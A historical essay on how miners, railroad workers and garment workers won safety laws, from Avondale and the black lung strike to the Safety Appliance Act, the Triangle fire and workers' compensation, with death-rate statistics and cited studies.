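American miners suffered a disaster like Hartley in September 1869, when fire broke out in the only shaft of the Avondale mine in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, and killed 110 people. Earlier that year, the Workingmen's Benevolent Association, a union of anthracite (hard coal) miners, had won a law providing for ventilation and a state inspector, but only in neighboring Schuylkill County. After the fire, the association sent a committee to the state capital with a member from each county union. The legislature passed a law covering all the anthracite mines in 1870.

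The law gave owners four months to provide a second way out, and let an inspector ask a court to close a mine that had only one. It provided for six inspectors, to be examined by boards of three miners and two mining engineers. It also barred boys under twelve from working underground and required a heated building where the men could wash and change. A second exit might have saved the men at Avondale. The washrooms had nothing to do with the fire, and their inclusion suggests how much an organized union could add to a bill once a disaster had made legislators willing to pass one.

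Enforcement was weaker. A judge upheld the law, but in 1872 the Luzerne court refused to close a mine with one exit because the mine was a tunnel and the act mentioned only slopes and shafts. Another case took a year and a half to reach trial. *From the Molly Maguires to the United Mine Workers*, a history of the anthracite unions, reports that the inspectors had more trouble with small independent owners than with the large companies. As the union declined, it won only two minor amendments in six years. A stronger code followed in 1885, with 52 general rules and certificates for foremen.

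The certificates ended up protecting mine owners, because in 1895 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that a certified foreman was an agent of the state and the owner was therefore not liable for the foreman's negligence. Miners also asked the state to certify miners, partly to keep out newer immigrants, whom they blamed for accidents. An 1889 law introduced this certification, but the miners said examiners cared more about collecting fees than failing anyone. The accident rate kept rising despite all these laws.

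### What the state laws did to death rates

Most coal states passed mining laws between 1869 and 1912. In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2006) found that states with more local coal unions passed their first laws sooner. A typical difference between states in the number of these unions raised the chance of adopting a law in a given year by 40 to 47 percent. Large mining companies had no clear effect on the timing, but after 1900 states with larger mines spent less per miner on inspection and tended to have fewer rules.

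Fishback also tested which rules reduced accident rates in the early twentieth century. Only three had an effect that was clearly more than chance: requiring foremen to visit workplaces more often, requiring miners to use explosives the government had approved as safer in gassy air, and barring miners from riding on coal cars. All three partly controlled what miners did. This mattered because, as Aldrich explains, men working in separate rooms were hard to supervise.

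Fishback suggests that employers used these rules to impose discipline they had struggled to enforce themselves. The prosecutions support this. Pennsylvania brought 489 cases under its mining laws between 1908 and 1911, of which 392 were against mine workers and only 27 against superintendents. In West Virginia in 1910, 159 of 163 prosecutions were against miners. In Ohio, fines collected in 1911 under a supposedly strict new law totaled $400.

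Larger inspection budgets did reduce accident rates, as both Fishback and Aldrich found. But states with a stronger United Mine Workers of America (UMWA), the main coal union after 1890, did not spend more on inspection. The union may have given up on inspectors who mostly prosecuted its members, and relied on its own agreements with employers. So the unions sped up the first laws, but most of the rules they campaigned for had no measurable effect on deaths. The exceptions needed someone to enforce them. (Whether union mines were safer than nonunion mines is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

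Mine disasters did less to change state law than their publicity would suggest. Fishback found almost no effect of large accidents on the number of rules or on inspection budgets. His figures in *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry* show that accidents killed 12,988 men underground in American soft-coal mines from 1906 to 1912, about 23 percent of them in large-scale accidents. In 1907, the year of the Monongah explosion, the death rate from smaller accidents was nearly the same as the year before.

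Congress responded to the explosions of that period by creating the Bureau of Mines in 1910. The bureau did research and gave advice, but its staff had no right to enter a mine until 1941, and even then they could not make an owner correct a danger. A 1952 act let them close a mine where danger was imminent, but it exempted underground mines with fewer than fifteen workers until Congress amended it in 1966.

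### The black lung strike

On November 20, 1968, an explosion at Consolidation Coal's No. 9 mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Tony Boyle, the president of the UMWA, defended the company in front of television cameras. Many miners were already unhappy with Boyle, who appointed the officials above their local unions instead of letting members elect them.

Before the explosion, some miners had begun organizing over black lung, or coal workers' pneumoconiosis, a disease caused by breathing fine coal dust. The cutting machines that spread through the mines after the 1940s produced much more of this dust. Britain had recognized black lung as an industrial injury in 1943, but most doctors in the United States still said that "miner's asthma" was a normal and fairly harmless condition, so miners who could no longer breathe properly rarely got workers' compensation. Delegates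 to UMWA conventions had been asking the union to take up the issue since 1942, but its leaders put them off until 1968 and then backed only a state-level campaign.

Facing South's *Too Sick to Work, Too Young to Die* (1984), a collection of miners' recollections, describes how a few local union activists in southern West Virginia began holding small meetings about black lung disease. The companies, most of the medical profession and the union hierarchy opposed them. Their main allies were three physicians, I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, who traveled from town to town explaining the disease. Young antipoverty volunteers helped connect the doctors with miners.

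In December 1968 a small group of miners in the town of Montgomery formed the Black Lung Association, with Charles Brooks, a Black miner, as president. The group hired a lawyer, Paul Kaufman, to supervise the drafting of a compensation bill. According to Clio, a guide to historical sites, the doctors were central to preparing it. The UMWA and the state labor federation then backed a rival bill, which the miners thought was much weaker.

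On February 18, 1969, while the legislature was in session, the miners at East Gulf in Raleigh County stopped work. East Gulf employed 282 men, and later accounts often give that figure as the number who began the strike. But the Beckley Post-Herald (1969) reported walkouts at eight other mines the same day, and Williams, in his May 1969 article *Black Lung Revolt in West Virginia*, puts the first strikers at about 2,000. The union's leaders had not authorized the strike.

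The strike spread across southern West Virginia within days. On February 26 more than 2,000 miners marched in Charleston, the state capital, some with "78-4" on their helmets for the 78 men killed at Farmington and four killed in another mine that year. The crowd jeered when a speaker mentioned Boyle. Governor Arch Moore promised a new bill in a special session, but the miners did not want to wait and went into the capitol to lobby. When a House committee approved a weak version of their bill, nearly all the state's miners, more than 40,000, stopped work. Miners in Ohio and Pennsylvania struck in sympathy, according to the Zinn Education Project's *Feb. 18, 1969*.

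The legislature passed a stronger bill on March 8. Williams dates the return to work to March 4, two weeks after the strike began, but in other accounts the miners stayed on strike until the governor signed the bill on March 11.

The law made black lung eligible for workers' compensation, with maximum benefits of about $45 to $50 a week. Under its most important clause, the state would presume that the mine had caused a miner's black lung if he had worked in a mine for at least two of the previous ten years. Without this clause, he would have had to prove the cause himself, against company doctors. The Black Lung Association still found the law deficient in seven areas. The law also did nothing to reduce the dust, because it only paid men who were already sick.

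### The Coal Act and what followed

The federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which President Nixon signed on December 30, 1969, went much further. It required at least four inspections a year of every underground coal mine, brought surface coal mines under federal safety law and made fines mandatory for violations. It limited coal dust in the air to 3 milligrams per cubic meter, falling to 2 milligrams after three years. It also provided federal money for miners disabled by black lung and for the widows of miners who had died of it. The program still paid 27,572 people in 2023, according to e-WV's *Black Lung Movement*.

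The Farmington explosion made a new safety law likely, but Congress might have written one that dealt only with gas and explosions, since nobody there had died of black lung. By the time Congress acted, miners had made dust a national issue through their own organization, medical experts and a strike that cost the companies money. The UMWA's leaders had members, money and lobbyists, but they had done much less with the same opportunity. In 1972 the members elected Arnold Miller, a miner who had been active in the black lung campaign, to replace Boyle.

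Opponents of the act said that it would not prevent accidents. One quoted two former directors of the Bureau of Mines as saying that laws would not lower the accident rate, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969*. The record since then is against them. NIOSH, the US research agency for workplace safety, found that both the number and the rate of coal-mining deaths fell steadily after the act. These are the federal mine safety agency's counts for selected years:

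| Year | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 483,000 | 643 | 1.33 |
| 1960 | 190,000 | 325 | 1.71 |
| 1970 | 144,000 | 260 | 1.80 |
| 1980 | 253,000 | 133 | 0.53 |
| 2000 | 108,000 | 38 | 0.35 |

The rate fell by about 70 percent in the 1970s after rising for two decades. That figure slightly overstates the change because an explosion in Kentucky killed 38 miners on December 30, 1970, which raised that year's rate, and because the later figures include office workers. But the 1969 rate was also high, at about 1.5.

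Mechanization does not explain the drop well. Machines replaced most of the workforce between 1950 and 1970, which greatly reduced deaths, but the risk to each remaining miner rose. In the 1970s the number of miners grew again and output per miner fell. Critics blamed the act for some of that decline, and a slower pace of work may itself have prevented accidents.

The shift to surface mining is a better rival explanation, because a miner in an open pit cannot die in a roof fall. Surface mines produced about 44 percent of American coal in 1970 and 59 percent in 1980. If surface mining had killed nobody and underground mining had stayed as dangerous as before, that shift would have cut deaths per ton by about 27 percent. Deaths per ton actually fell by about 60 percent, so underground mining must also have become much safer. The new inspections and fines are the most likely reason, although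 this kind of comparison cannot separate their effect from that of better equipment that owners might have bought anyway.

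## How did American railroad workers and garment workers win safety laws?

American railroad workers won a federal safety law in 1893, and New York's garment workers won a much broader set of state laws after a factory fire in 1911. Both groups relied more on middle-class reformers and sympathetic politicians than the coal miners did. The railroad law mainly covered two pieces of equipment, and one of the dangers it targeted fell by more than half. The effect of the New York laws is much harder to measure.

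### Link-and-pin couplers and hand brakes

In the 1880s most American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. If he mistimed this, the couplers crushed his fingers or hand. Many cars also had heavy wooden blocks beside the coupler to absorb the shock. ORHF, a website on railroad history, cites an 1879 survey of five railroads in which the gap between these blocks ranged from 12½ to 28 inches, so a brakeman could not count on having room for his body.

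Experience did not always protect brakemen. Edward Laughlin, a 21-year-old Iowan, had coupled thousands of cars before one night in 1868, when two sets of cars met too fast and drove a brake rod into his stomach. *Courting Risk*, a study of Iowa's railroad workers (Williams-Searle, 1999), tells his story and cites a union magazine's explanation that brakemen ignored a rule to guide the coupling link with a stick partly because they feared other men would laugh at them.

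Setting hand brakes killed more men than coupling cars. To slow a freight train, brakemen climbed along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a wheel on each one, and some fell off or hit a low bridge. In 1889 these accidents killed 3.25 of every thousand American trainmen (train crews), while coupling killed 1.73, according to Aldrich. Trainmen's total death rate was 8.52 per thousand, twice the British rate.

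Inventors had already developed safer equipment. In 1873, Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, patented a coupler that worked like two hooked hands. Its steel jaws locked when the cars met, and a worker could release them without standing between the cars. George Westinghouse's air brake used compressed air piped through the train, so the engineer could brake all the cars from the locomotive. Railroads put both devices on passenger trains long before they put them on most freight trains.

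Freight cars were a harder problem because railroads constantly exchanged them. A Janney coupler did little good if the next car had a link and pin, so each railroad had a reason to wait for the others. Inventors had also patented more than 4,000 couplers by 1887. That year the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of railroad managers, recommended the Janney type, and in 1888 the patent's owners let other manufacturers make compatible couplers without a fee. But fewer than a tenth of the nation's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers in 1888, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* (2006).

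### Coffin, the commissioners and the brotherhoods

Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, joined the state's Board of Railroad Commissioners in 1883. The board had previously called trainmen's deaths an inevitable part of the job. Coffin rode freight trains to see the work for himself, then wrote to religious and family newspapers across the country. In *Safety Appliances on the Railroads*, he recalls mailing more than two thousand letters in one day. He wrote it from memory in 1902 and gave himself the leading role, so it is better evidence of how he campaigned than of how much he achieved.

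Coffin also attended brake tests that the Master Car Builders ran at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. Every brake failed on fifty-car trains, because an emergency stop could wreck the cars at the back. Westinghouse spent about three months redesigning his brake and returned that September. Coffin wept when he saw it bring a fifty-car train from forty miles an hour to a stop within 500 feet, with hardly a jolt.

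No reliable national figures on casualties existed, so Coffin estimated them from Iowa's. When he presented his conclusions to a meeting of state railroad commissioners in Washington in 1888, they protested that he must be wrong. Kentucky's commissioners went home to check and found that their state's casualties were even worse than Iowa's.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a new federal agency that regulated railroads, then published the first national count of deaths and injuries among railroad workers. In the year to June 1889, 1,972 died and 20,028 were injured. The companies supplied these figures and probably left out many injuries, but they were bad enough for President Benjamin Harrison to compare the trainmen's danger to that of soldiers at war.

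The railroad unions, known as brotherhoods, joined the campaign fairly late. They had begun largely as insurance societies and told employers that their members were unusually sober and skilled. A maimed member undermined that claim, and Williams-Searle finds that many members blamed injuries on the injured men's incompetence or drinking. Their attitude changed in the late 1880s, when railroads stopped giving disabled men lighter jobs and set up relief funds that competed with the brotherhoods' insurance. In 1889 more than ten thousand members of the brakemen's brotherhood petitioned the Interstate Commerce Commission for a safety law.

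Later writers disagree about the brotherhoods' role. Invention & Technology calls them "surprisingly passive," while BLET, the modern engineers' union, describes its predecessor as the leading advocate of railroad safety. The brotherhoods did not start the campaign, but the ten thousand signatures show they were not passive, and their support became important in Congress.

State laws also helped. Massachusetts required safer couplers on new and newly repaired cars in 1884, and Iowa passed a stronger law, drafted by Coffin, in 1890. Since one car might cross several states, conflicting requirements led part of the industry to favor a federal standard, as McDonald (1993) explains in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*. Railroads that had already bought automatic couplers also had reason to want one, because their men still had to handle other companies' unequipped cars. Coffin recalled that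 the Vanderbilt family's railroads privately encouraged him. But most railroad executives who testified opposed the bill. The president of the Pennsylvania Railroad said his company would install the equipment before the proposed deadline anyway and did not need a law.

The bill came to its final vote in the House on February 27, 1893, under a procedure requiring a two-thirds majority. Opponents had read out telegrams from southern railroad workers who supposedly did not want it. Coffin gave every representative a pamphlet of resolutions from the brotherhoods, which had more than 100,000 members. George Wise of Virginia, who was managing the bill, held up the pamphlet and called the telegrams frauds. The House passed the bill by 181 votes to 85, three more than it needed. The margin was so small that the brotherhoods' resolutions may have made the difference.

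### A deadline that moved twice

*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, applied to trains that crossed state lines. From January 1, 1898, every car needed couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Every train needed enough air-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. The act also barred railroads from arguing that a worker injured by an illegal car had assumed the risk.

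Congress let the ICC extend the deadline for good cause, and the railroads soon asked for five more years. The Pennsylvania Railroad, which had promised to finish early, had equipped only about half its cars and blamed hard times. A severe depression had begun in 1893, but Coffin pointed out that the Chicago & Alton, the first railroad on the petition, had paid an 8 percent dividend every year.

In December 1897 the ICC gave railroads two more years to comply and required progress reports every six months, according to the entry *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2* in the Monthly Catalog, an index of government publications. By the middle of 1898, about 68 percent of cars had safety couplers. An order of December 1899, also listed in the Monthly Catalog, added seven months and moved the deadline to August 1, 1900.

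Five days after that deadline, a brakeman in Utah named W. O. Johnson lost a hand while coupling a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but of types that would not lock together. An appeals court ruled for the railroad, partly because it did not consider a locomotive a "car." The federal government took Johnson's side, and the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1904. Congress had already passed a second act in 1903 to close gaps in the first. In 1908 the Court ruled that a railroad with defective equipment could not excuse itself by showing it had taken reasonable care.

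### What happened to coupling deaths

McDonald reprints yearly counts of trainmen killed and injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. They give these rates:

| Year | Trainmen | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
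| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908, the death rate among trainmen coupling cars fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent. At the 1893 rate, about 486 trainmen would have died this way in 1908, instead of 198.

The act deserves only part of the credit for this. The largest drop in deaths came in its first year, before the railroads had to install anything and when the depression had cut traffic. Railroads had also begun buying the equipment before 1893, partly because it made them more productive. But injuries kept falling after traffic recovered, as the last cars got their couplers. The recorded figures probably understate the improvement, because a 1901 law made the railroads report accidents every month. The act most likely brought forward by several years a change that the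 railroads would otherwise have made slowly and unevenly.

Railroad work remained dangerous after the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. Aldrich's figures show that between 1889 and 1901 trainmen's death rate fell by 55 percent for coupling and 38 percent for braking, but by only 14 percent overall. Deaths from all other causes rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand. The brotherhoods pressed for more equipment laws after 1900 and got many of them, but Aldrich judges that these had little total effect because they dealt with minor risks.

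### The shirtwaist strike and the Triangle fire

In November 1909, about 20,000 New York makers of shirtwaists (women's blouses) went on strike. Most were young immigrant women, and they belonged to or soon joined the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union. They mainly wanted higher pay, shorter hours and union recognition. Workers at the Triangle Waist Company are also commonly said to have asked for unlocked doors and better fire escapes. By February 1910 most firms had made agreements with the union, but Triangle refused to recognize it. Unions kept pressing the city over factory safety in the months before the Triangle fire, according to KMUW's *How Devastating Tragedy Led Real Workplace Reform*.

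Triangle occupied the top three floors of a ten-story building near Washington Square. On the afternoon of March 25, 1911, a fire started in a littered workroom and spread quickly. The workers on the eighth and tenth floors got out, but many on the ninth found exits that were locked or blocked by machinery. The fire department's ladders reached only to the seventh floor. The fire killed 146 people, about forty of whom jumped from the windows. The owners had refused to install sprinklers, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Our History*. The law already prohibited locking the doors during working hours, but a jury acquitted the owners of manslaughter because the jurors were not sure the owners knew the door was locked.

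### What the allies wanted

Civic and religious leaders held a meeting at the Metropolitan Opera House that led to a Committee on Safety, which lobbied for a state investigation. Rose Schneiderman, a cap maker and union organizer, told the mostly well-off audience that she had no interest in good fellowship and that working people could save themselves only through a strong movement of their own. A few days later, on April 5, more than 100,000 people marched in a funeral procession.

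Her speech reflected a difference among the allies. The garment unions wanted agreements with employers that they could enforce themselves. The agreement they won in the cloak trade in 1910 set up a joint board of union, employer and public representatives to inspect the shops. The Women's Trade Union League, in which wealthy women worked alongside wage earners such as Schneiderman, wanted both unions and laws. Its members had walked the picket lines in 1909 and raised bail for arrested strikers. The Consumers' League, a largely middle-class group, focused more on legislation. Its New York secretary, Frances Perkins, had already been lobbying for a 54-hour week for women when she saw the Triangle workers jump.

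Tammany Hall, the Democratic organization that dominated New York City politics, wanted to keep the votes of immigrant workers, some of whom were turning to the Socialists. Yet its police had arrested the shirtwaist strikers, and Edward Moseley, the ICC's secretary and another leading lobbyist for the Safety Appliance Act, complained that all but one of Tammany's congressmen had voted against the Act in 1893. Unlike the reformers, though, Tammany controlled votes in the state legislature. Two Tammany legislators, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, introduced the bills that created the Factory Investigating Commission on June 30, 1911.

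### How the commission worked

Wagner, the majority leader of the state senate, chaired the commission, and Smith was vice-chairman. The other members included Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor; Mary Dreier, who led the New York branch of the Women's Trade Union League; and businessmen. The commission could compel witnesses to testify under oath and investigate fire hazards, sanitation, disease, work done in tenements, and how well the state's factory inspectors did their job. Its mandate first covered only the nine largest cities, but the legislature later removed that limit.

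In 1911 and 1912 the commission held 59 public hearings and heard 472 witnesses, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*. Its staff inspected 3,385 workplaces, and the commissioners visited 50 themselves. Perkins arranged some of these visits and later recalled making Wagner crawl through a hole in a wall to a factory's so-called fire escape, an icy ladder that ended twelve feet above the ground. The commission also sent questionnaires to employers, union leaders, engineers and fire officers asking what the law should require, according to SNAC's *New York (State). Factory Investigating Commission*.

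The investigation soon went far beyond fire. Abram Elkus, its chief lawyer, said at the first hearing that poor sanitation and industrial disease were a greater danger than fire. The staff visited 359 chemical plants and found that only 41 had fans to remove gas and dust. Workers in these plants handled lead, arsenic and mercury, often without knowing what they were. No single disaster had drawn attention to the plants, so a law written only in response to the Triangle fire would probably have ignored them.

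Between 1912 and 1914 the legislature passed 13 of the commission's 17 bills. The new laws covered fire safety, ventilation, machine guards, elevators, foundries, bakeries and stores. Sources disagree on the total. The U.S. Department of Labor counts 20 safety and health laws, The Chief, a New York labor newspaper, counts 36 new laws in four years, and KMUW counts 60. The counts probably differ partly because some include laws on working hours and child labor.

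Employers called the code costly and impractical. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Fire*, a spokesman for the city's retail bakers predicted in 1913 that one bill would close practically every cellar bakery within five years. Opponents gained ground after the legislature removed Governor William Sulzer, a supporter of the commission, that year. They introduced bills to narrow the legal definition of a factory and hand enforcement to local authorities. The commission's allies held a public meeting against these bills in March 1915. Several passed, but the governor vetoed all except one.

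### One device against a whole code

The coupler rule was much easier to enforce than the factory code. An inspector could see a car's coupler from beside the track, and once a railroad had fitted it, it protected every crew that handled the car. Railroads could also enforce the braking rule on each other, since the 1893 act let a company that met the rule refuse cars without compatible brakes. A factory inspector who found a door unlocked could not know whether the foreman would lock it the next day. Enforcing the code took many inspectors making repeated visits, or workers who could complain without losing their jobs.

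New York's system also had gaps. In July 1913, a fire at a clothing factory in Binghamton killed about thirty people. The state labor department's industrial board responded by requiring enclosed stairways in factories of up to four stories with more than 25 people working above the ground floor, according to the reform magazine The Survey (1913). An advantage of the system was that the board could make this change without waiting for the legislature to pass another law.

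There is no good count of deaths per worker in New York's factories, by cause, that is comparable to the coupling figures and runs from before 1911 until the code had been in force for some years. There are also no reliable figures on how often inspectors visited or what they made owners fix. Even a full count of deaths would be hard to interpret, because large factory fires were rare enough that several years without one could be luck, and because New York's workers' compensation law, which took effect in 1914, gave employers another reason to prevent accidents.

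## Did making employers pay for accidents make machines safer?

Workers' compensation probably reduced deaths from machinery in American factories, but deaths in coal mines rose after states adopted it. Under this no-fault system, injured workers receive fixed benefits and usually give up the right to sue. Reformers expected it to prevent accidents as well as support the injured, because employers who had to pay for injuries would have a reason to buy machine guards.

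### Germany and Britain

Germany gave injured workers a right to sue in 1871, but outside the railways they had to prove the owner was to blame, and few could afford a long court case. Employers disliked the law too. *Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) quotes a steel company director who complained that a lawsuit turned the worker into "a pensioner" if he won and "a beggar" if he lost.

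The German government tried to suppress the workers' movement and later hoped to win workers over with social insurance. Its accident insurance law of 1884 made the employers in each industry join a mutual association, which paid injured workers out of its members' contributions. A permanently disabled worker received two-thirds of his previous pay. A widow received 20 percent of her husband's pay, with another 15 percent for each child. Workers paid nothing to the associations, but they did contribute to the sickness funds that covered the first thirteen weeks after an accident. In return for this insurance, workers lost the right to sue their employers.

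British unions had spent years trying to abolish the fellow-servant rule. An 1880 act weakened it, but employers could get workers to sign away their rights under the act. An 1893 bill would have abolished the rule and banned such waivers. The House of Lords insisted on allowing the waivers, and the government dropped the bill. The politician Joseph Chamberlain then promoted compensation without proof of fault as an alternative.

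Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 covered railways, mines, quarries, factories and some building work. It gave an injured worker half his pay, up to £1 a week, from the third week. The family of a man killed at work received three years' pay, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. Workers could still sue instead, and employers did not have to insure.

### Why American employers, insurers and unions agreed

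American unions also began by trying to make lawsuits easier to win. Around 1900 the American Federation of Labor wanted states to take away employers' common-law defenses. It distrusted government schemes because its leaders thought business controlled politics.

The fullest account of what happened next is a book by Fishback and the economist Shawn Kantor. One chapter, *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), reports that the number of states with laws limiting at least one of the defenses in industries other than railroads rose from seven in 1900 to 23 by 1911.

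These laws disappointed the unions. Many injured workers still received nothing, and those who hired a lawyer usually gave up 20 to 50 percent of what they won. Employers also complained that only 25 to 40 percent of their liability premiums reached injured workers (Kantor and Fishback, 1994, *Coalition Formation and the Adoption of Workers' Compensation*). In 1909 the federation changed its position and passed four resolutions in favor of workers' compensation.

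But the liability campaign had helped change employers' minds. State supreme courts decided 154 cases about workplace accidents outside the railroads in 1900 and 490 in 1911. Washington State's supreme court came close to ruling that any machine that had injured a worker must have lacked a necessary guard. Liability insurance rates there rose from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of payroll, even for a new plant with every safety device.

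Employers could expect to pay more in total under workers' compensation, but they would know roughly how much, and some expected to recover the cost through lower wages. They could not get the same certainty from private contracts, because courts refused to enforce agreements made before an injury in which a worker gave up the right to sue. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed workers' compensation in 1911.

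Insurance companies had found it hard to sell accident policies to individual workers. They could not tell careful workers from careless ones, and the workers most likely to be hurt had the most reason to buy. Aetna capped coal miners' death benefits at as little as $250. Workers' compensation let the companies insure a whole payroll at once. By 1920 they were collecting $114 million a year in compensation premiums, nearly three times what Fishback and Kantor estimate they had lost in liability business.

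New York passed a compulsory compensation law in 1910. The state's highest court struck it down as an unconstitutional taking of employers' property on March 24, 1911, the day before the Triangle fire. Most other states therefore let employers choose whether to join the compensation system, but took all three common-law defenses away from those who stayed out. Between 1911 and 1921 the legislatures of 43 states passed compensation laws, although Missouri's voters rejected theirs.

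Fishback and Kantor also tested which factors led states to adopt workers' compensation sooner. Union strength had the largest effect of those they measured, although they had to estimate that strength from each state's mix of industries. A law limiting the common-law defenses raised the chance that a state would adopt compensation in a given year by about 8 percentage points. Unions therefore helped by lobbying for compensation after 1909, and their earlier campaign had already made the old system expensive for employers.

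### What the unions disagreed about

Some unions thought compensation would do less for safety than lawsuits. In Illinois, the state labor federation and the miners' union supported compensation. The Chicago Federation of Labor and the railway trainmen wanted to abolish employers' common-law defenses instead, arguing that large court awards would force employers to prevent accidents. The legislature passed bills for both in 1911, but the governor signed only the compensation bill, as Fishback and Kantor recount in another chapter, *The Political Process of Adopting Workers' Compensation* (2000).

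Ohio's unions wanted injured workers to be able to choose between the fixed benefits and a lawsuit. Employers objected that they would then pay every injured worker and still face the largest court awards. The 1911 compromise let workers sue if their employer had broken a machine-guarding law or had caused the injury deliberately. Employers who left their machines unguarded therefore still faced the greatest financial risk.

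The longest dispute was over who would sell the insurance. Union leaders wanted a state fund with a monopoly because they believed private insurers made their profits by refusing to pay injured workers. Insurers called the proposal socialism. Seven states set up monopoly funds, and ten set up funds that competed with private companies (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Fractious Disputes over State Insurance*).

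Unions usually needed allies to win a monopoly fund. In Washington, reform-minded Republicans passed one in 1911 with support from lumber and mining companies, which expected lower premiums. Ohio's insurers fought the state fund in the courts and at elections until the legislature barred them from the market in 1917. In Minnesota, a coalition of farmers and unions revived the proposal in 1919 but lost by one vote in the state senate.

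It is not clear that injured workers did better under state funds. Private insurers in Minnesota paid out only about half of their premiums, but the law made them hold large reserves. A 1919 study found that workers in Ohio waited an average of 37 days for their first payment from the state fund, while workers in Massachusetts, which had no state fund, waited 19.

Holding out for a better law also delayed compensation in Missouri. Unions there disagreed about whether to accept a weak law and improve it later or demand a state fund at once. The state's voters rejected compensation measures in 1920, 1922 and 1924, the last of which organized labor had written, and did not approve one until 1926.

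### What a death cost in New Jersey

*The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) shows how much more a worker's death cost employers under the new laws. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the widow and two children of a man who had earned the national average of $14.83 a week received $6.67 a week for 300 weeks. With $100 for the funeral, this was worth about $1,840 at the time of his death, or two and a half years' pay. Under the old rules, the average payment, counting families who got nothing, had been about $370, or half a year's pay.

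Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers and an average of 1.9 die in accidents each year, roughly the rate in Oregon's industries at the time. Suppose also that better guards would prevent one death every two years.

| | Before the law | Under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's expected cost of one death | $370 | $1,840 |
| Yearly cost of deaths in the factory | $700 | $3,500 |
| Yearly saving from the guards | $185 | $920 |

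If the guards cost $500 a year, an employer who cared only about money would not have bought them before the law but would buy them under it. Preventing injuries would save him more, since deaths made up only about 40 percent of the expected benefits. But if the guards cost $1,500 a year, his savings from the deaths they prevented would still not cover them. The law made a death cost the employer five times as much as before, but still much less than a man in his twenties would have earned over his working life.

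Employers did not bear all of this cost. Fishback and Kantor found that hourly wages in nonunion coal districts fell by about 2.7 cents for every extra cent of expected benefits, which was more than the insurance cost the employer. Wages fell by about 0.4 cents in fully unionized coal districts, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and did not fall at all in the unionized building trades. The result for union miners is less certain than the one for the building trades because it disappeared in one version of the calculation.

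Nonunion workers thus paid for much of their own insurance through lower wages. The insurance was still valuable to them because they had found it hard to buy privately. Families in states with higher benefits saved less, presumably because they needed less money set aside for an accident. Employers also still had a reason to buy guards, since each accident they prevented saved them from paying benefits.

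### When the premium ignores the firm's own record

The New Jersey example assumes that the employer pays for his own accidents. Most employers bought insurance, so their incentive to prevent accidents depended on experience rating, the practice of setting an employer's premium by his accident record. American insurers matched premiums to accident records fairly well for whole industries and states. They were less accurate for individual firms, whose premiums they adjusted using inspections and past accidents.

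Germany's accident insurance associations hardly charged firms for their own accidents. Each association sorted its members' plants into a few risk classes, and every plant in a class paid the same rate. If a firm paid 1 percent of its association's contributions, an accident that cost 5,000 marks added about 50 marks to its bill, and the other members paid the rest. A firm that bought guards therefore paid the full price, while nearly all of the savings went to its competitors. The classes could also be very crude. In 1897 one association charged gun drillers and smelters of metals other than iron the same rate, although its own figures showed that gun drillers cost more than twice as much to insure as the smelters.

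Among insured German workers, the death rate from accidents fell slowly between the mid-1880s and 1914, and the rate of serious injuries fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914. The rate of all recorded accidents more than doubled between the mid-1880s and 1914, and began to fall only after 1907. Guinnane and Streb blame the weak incentives for this, but they also show that the total is misleading, because the increase came from minor accidents, whose records are unreliable.

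Over the same period, the imperial insurance office pressed the associations to use more risk classes and to enforce safety rules of their own. In 1890 it had counted 731 workers injured in gears, most of which had no protective cover. One iron and steel association in western Germany increased its risk classes from 7 to 33 in 1910, after more than a decade of resistance. The associations also hired more inspectors, who could recommend fines for firms that broke the rules.

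Guinnane and Streb estimate that having 10 percent more risk classes reduced deaths by about 8 percent and serious injuries by 12 percent, and that spending 10 percent more on enforcement reduced deaths by 1.5 percent and serious injuries by 1.8 percent. The enforcement estimate is more reliable, because in a simpler comparison of each association with itself from year to year, more spending on enforcement went with fewer deaths, but more risk classes had no clear effect. Germany's experience is therefore better evidence for inspection than for pricing by risk, although fines came to only about 51 marks per million marks of wages in 1913.

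### Deaths from machinery

In 1976, the economist James Chelius published the main study of American machinery deaths. He used death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940 to count deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles. Of these deaths, 87 percent happened at workplaces. He compared states before and after they changed their laws, taking account of their safety regulations. Machinery deaths fell after states adopted workers' compensation. They also fell after states limited the common-law defenses, so the Chicago unions were right that wider liability could prevent accidents too.

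Fishback and Kantor point out a serious weakness in this study. Chelius divided the deaths by each state's whole labor force because he did not know how many people worked near machines, or for how long. If a state's factories cut their hours in the years when it adopted compensation, deaths would have fallen even if the law did nothing.

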